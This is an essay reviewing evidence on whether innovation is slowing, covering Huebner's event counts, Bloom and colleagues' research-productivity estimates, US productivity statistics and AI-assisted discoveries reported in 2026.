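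A logistic curve can fit the data well past its midpoint and still give wrong predictions. One of Modis's favourite examples was American oil production, whose running total had followed a logistic curve very closely. On such a curve, yearly output keeps falling after its peak, as American output mostly did after 1970. But drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and between 2008 and 2018 output more than doubled and broke the 1970 record. Modis also held that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten American adults now use the internet.

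## Later evidence on the points in dispute

### Do other lists show the same fall?

One way to check Huebner's list of events is to compare it with counts of innovations from other sources. Woodley (2012), in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, used Huebner's series to argue that a decline in inherited intelligence has slowed innovation in the West. He also compared it with a series that the political scientist Charles Murray published in 2003. Kaplinski (2013), in slides with the same title as Woodley's paper, reports that the two series correlate at 0.865 over 50 decades, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This comparison doesn't depend on the argument about intelligence, for which Woodley took his early figures from a computer model because IQ tests did not exist in 1455.

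Although high, the correlation of 0.865 is weak evidence of a decline, because Murray's series stops in 1950, before most of the fall on Huebner's curve. The curve had risen about fivefold from the 1450s to its peak and had then fallen by less than a fifth by 1950, so the rise dominates any comparison over those centuries. An imaginary series that matched the curve until 1840 and then kept climbing at its earlier average pace until 1945 would still correlate with it at more than 0.95.

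Murray's list may also share the distortions of Huebner's. Murray judged importance by the space that reference works give to people and events, and the historians who write those works have the same trouble judging recent decades as Bunch and Hellemans. If two lists draw on the same book, they agree partly because they share that source. A useful check would use a source whose errors have a different cause.

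Buera and colleagues used language models to search English Wikipedia articles on science and technology for innovations, and to record when and where each one first worked. They found 54,079 up to 1999, more than seven times as many as Huebner counted. They stopped at 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to cover newer innovations. They write that innovations per person in the world have "increased tremendously over the very long run". This doesn't rule out a dip since 1873.

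The figures for single countries are more informative. Britain's rate was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. Germany's and France's fell after the Second World War, but the American rate has risen steadily for two centuries. If the world were running out of things worth inventing, the rates in the leading countries should all have fallen at about the same time, since their inventors draw on much the same technology. The American rise also conflicts with Huebner's patent series, in which invention per American fell for decades after 1916.

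Wikipedia's volunteers started in 2001 and probably find it easier to write about a computer from the 1980s than a loom from the 1840s, which would inflate the recent counts. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patent applications from 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with many innovations per person also had many patents per person. English-speaking countries did not stand out. Because these checks compare countries, they don't test for bias between periods, which is what matters in the dispute between Huebner and Smart. The dataset is still a better test than Murray's, because it probably overcounts recent innovations, whereas Smart suspected chronicles of undercounting them. Its results suggest that the decline Huebner found depends heavily on the choice of list.

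### Does a falling rate mean that a limit is near?

Economists usually divide progress by the number of people working on it, and not by everyone alive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For the American economy, they measure growth by total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The number of researchers is an estimate of how many people the country's spending on research and other intellectual property could have hired. In the working paper of 2017, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Growth itself slowed by less than a factor of two. They repeated the exercise for narrower fields:

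| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease (by clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Wheat (the slower of two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 |

Research productivity can fall while progress stays steady, as it did with computer chips. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People who bought computers would have seen only the steady doubling, because the decline showed up in how many researchers chip companies had to employ.

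Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, so doubling a chip's density counts the same in 1971 as in 2014. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In absolute terms, chip researchers became much more productive. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about three million, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971.

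Falling research productivity doesn't imply a ceiling either. One model that Bloom and colleagues find broadly consistent with their evidence is

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β sets how quickly further improvement gets harder. If S grows at a constant rate, A grows at that rate divided by β. They put β at 3.4 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for chips, which is why chips improved so quickly even though their research productivity was falling faster than the economy's.

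If the number of researchers stops growing, A^β in this equation rises by the same amount every year, so technology keeps improving forever, but ever more slowly. With β at 3.4 and growth starting at 1.5% a year, the next doubling of A would take about 190 years, compared with 46 at a steady 1.5%. The doubling after that would take almost 2,000. This forecast is bleak, and arguably close to what Huebner feared, but the equation sets no upper limit on technology, so there is no total of which 85% could have been used up.

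*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) reaches a similar result with another measure. It finds that knowledge grows much more slowly than the number of publications, so each publication adds less on average. About 9% of scientific output accounts for 91% of the knowledge. If knowledge does grow by a constant amount each year, the amount added per person each year falls whenever population grows, even if knowledge is not approaching a limit.

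Some economists deny that ideas are getting harder to find. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out that companies have kept raising their research budgets, which would be strange if the money bought 8–10% less every year. They linked American manufacturers' research spending from 1976 to 2018 to the productivity of their plants a year later, using about 670,000 yearly observations. In the years to 1991, a company that spent 10% more on research had plants that were about 0.1% more productive. By 2008–2018 the difference was almost 0.2%. The result was similar when they used only the changes in spending predicted from tax credits, which makes it less likely that the link arises simply because successful companies spend more on research.

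The yearly return on research rose from 8.8% to 23.5% if research loses its value at a commonly assumed rate. But Ando and colleagues think research now loses its value faster. They estimate that the yearly loss rose from about 12% to 32%, with wide margins of error, based on how much companies cut their own research when rivals spend more. After subtracting this loss, the return may not have risen.

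This partly reconciles the two papers. If a carmaker's new engine takes customers from a rival with a two-year-old engine, the carmaker earns a large return on its research, but much of its gain is the rival's loss. Companies can therefore get more from research while the economy gets less growth from each researcher.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, reach a related conclusion from 45 years of data on American firms. Patents per unit of research have risen, and firms that patent more still become more productive, but firms' growth has declined after accounting for patenting. The rise in patents could partly reflect more favorable patent law. But Ando and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found that breakthrough patents had also become more responsive to research spending.

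Bloom and colleagues' findings therefore support only Huebner's weaker claim, that sustaining progress takes more effort, though this depends on what counts as progress. None of these studies finds that worthwhile technologies are nearly exhausted.

### Does unseen innovation show up in productivity?

If machines were producing a growing flow of improvements that chroniclers missed, companies should have been able to make more with each hour of work. Smart's review appeared just after a decade in which output per hour grew unusually fast. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) provides the first four growth rates below, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) provides the last two.

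| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6% | 44 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 33 |

Growth more than halved after 2004, as smartphones, online maps and video calls were spreading. Someone who agrees with Smart could reply that the statistics miss these things, much as chroniclers do. But that would explain the slowdown only if the statistics missed far more after 2004 than before.

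Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found little support for the idea that mismeasurement explains the slowdown. The slowdown occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that make or use the most information technology, where unmeasured gains should have been largest. The lost output was also too large for unmeasured gains to explain. Without the slowdown, American GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher by the mid-2010s, or $9,200 per person, and the largest estimate he found of what people gain from internet-linked technology was less than a third of that.

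This test would miss some of the innovation Smart had in mind. He expected inventors to turn to entertainment, status and social life, and a free service that makes evenings more enjoyable may add almost nothing to output per hour. That explanation works less well for his main example, the computerised car industry. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by only 0.1% a year from late 2007 to late 2019, and has grown by 0.5% a year since. The average since 1987 is 2.1%, which implies growth of more than 3.5% a year from 1987 to late 2007. So Smart was describing a real boom, but it ended soon after he wrote. Manufacturing includes much more than cars, and its productivity might have grown even more slowly without computers, but a growing stream of hidden improvements should have had a more visible effect on these figures.

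Productivity growth has recovered since 2019 to 2.1% a year, the same as its average since 1947, which is awkward for Huebner. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau's most recent release, gives the same figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Yet the rate of innovation on Huebner's curve fell by about four fifths between 1950 and 2024. Output per hour is an imperfect measure of innovation because it also depends on investment, skills and management, and research effort has grown enormously. But if such a steep fall in innovation barely affects productivity, there seems to be little reason to worry about it.

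### What happens when machines innovate?

In 2005 Smart and Huebner could only speculate about machines that make important discoveries. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

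This is close to the opposite of what Smart expected. The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody will ever read all of it, and it is about as abstract as an innovation can be. But people noticed it immediately, because mathematicians had wanted the answer for 167 years. An abstract improvement to a car's supply chain goes unnoticed mainly because few people outside the company were waiting for it.

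It is less clear how much of an innovation belongs to the machine. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In September, Anthropic had announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's report (October 2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic had said that it did not train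 Claude on users' transcripts, The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Who gets credit for the enzyme system wouldn't matter to Huebner, but the system would still be a problem for his method. Nobody knew its function as of early October, so a historian working today couldn't tell whether it will become as important as CRISPR or be forgotten.

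Machine discoveries may go unnoticed more because there are so many of them than because they are abstract. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. Huebner's equation gives about 22 important events for the whole world in 2026. A book in the style of Bunch and Hellemans would probably mention the release once, or pick out two or three of the results, and leave the rest uncounted. This gives Smart a better argument than the one he made in 2005, although many of the results may not deserve to be counted.

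Evidence on whether machines are speeding up research is mixed and comes mostly from AI companies. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's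 recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

Google and Anthropic may really differ, or they may have measured progress differently. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they don't rise and fall together. Either way, Google's experience is a reason for caution about Smart's argument, because machines there were doing a great deal of work that outsiders couldn't see, and by the company's own index this had not made progress any faster. Progress did speed up at Anthropic, but part of it is hidden for a reason Smart didn't mention. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

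Huebner's forecasts for 2018 and 2024 are still hard to check, because nobody has extended the events list to those years using the same standard. The discoveries of 2026 are better evidence for one of his two explanations for the decline than for the other. A proof about prime numbers does little to show whether many worthwhile technologies remain, because nobody can sell it as a product. But it fits his second explanation, that innovation was running into the limits of the human brain, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem 14 years before Huebner's peak and generations of mathematicians failed to solve it without a machine's help. Huebner had suggested that artificial intelligence might raise the rate of innovation again, and it has done so in mathematics.
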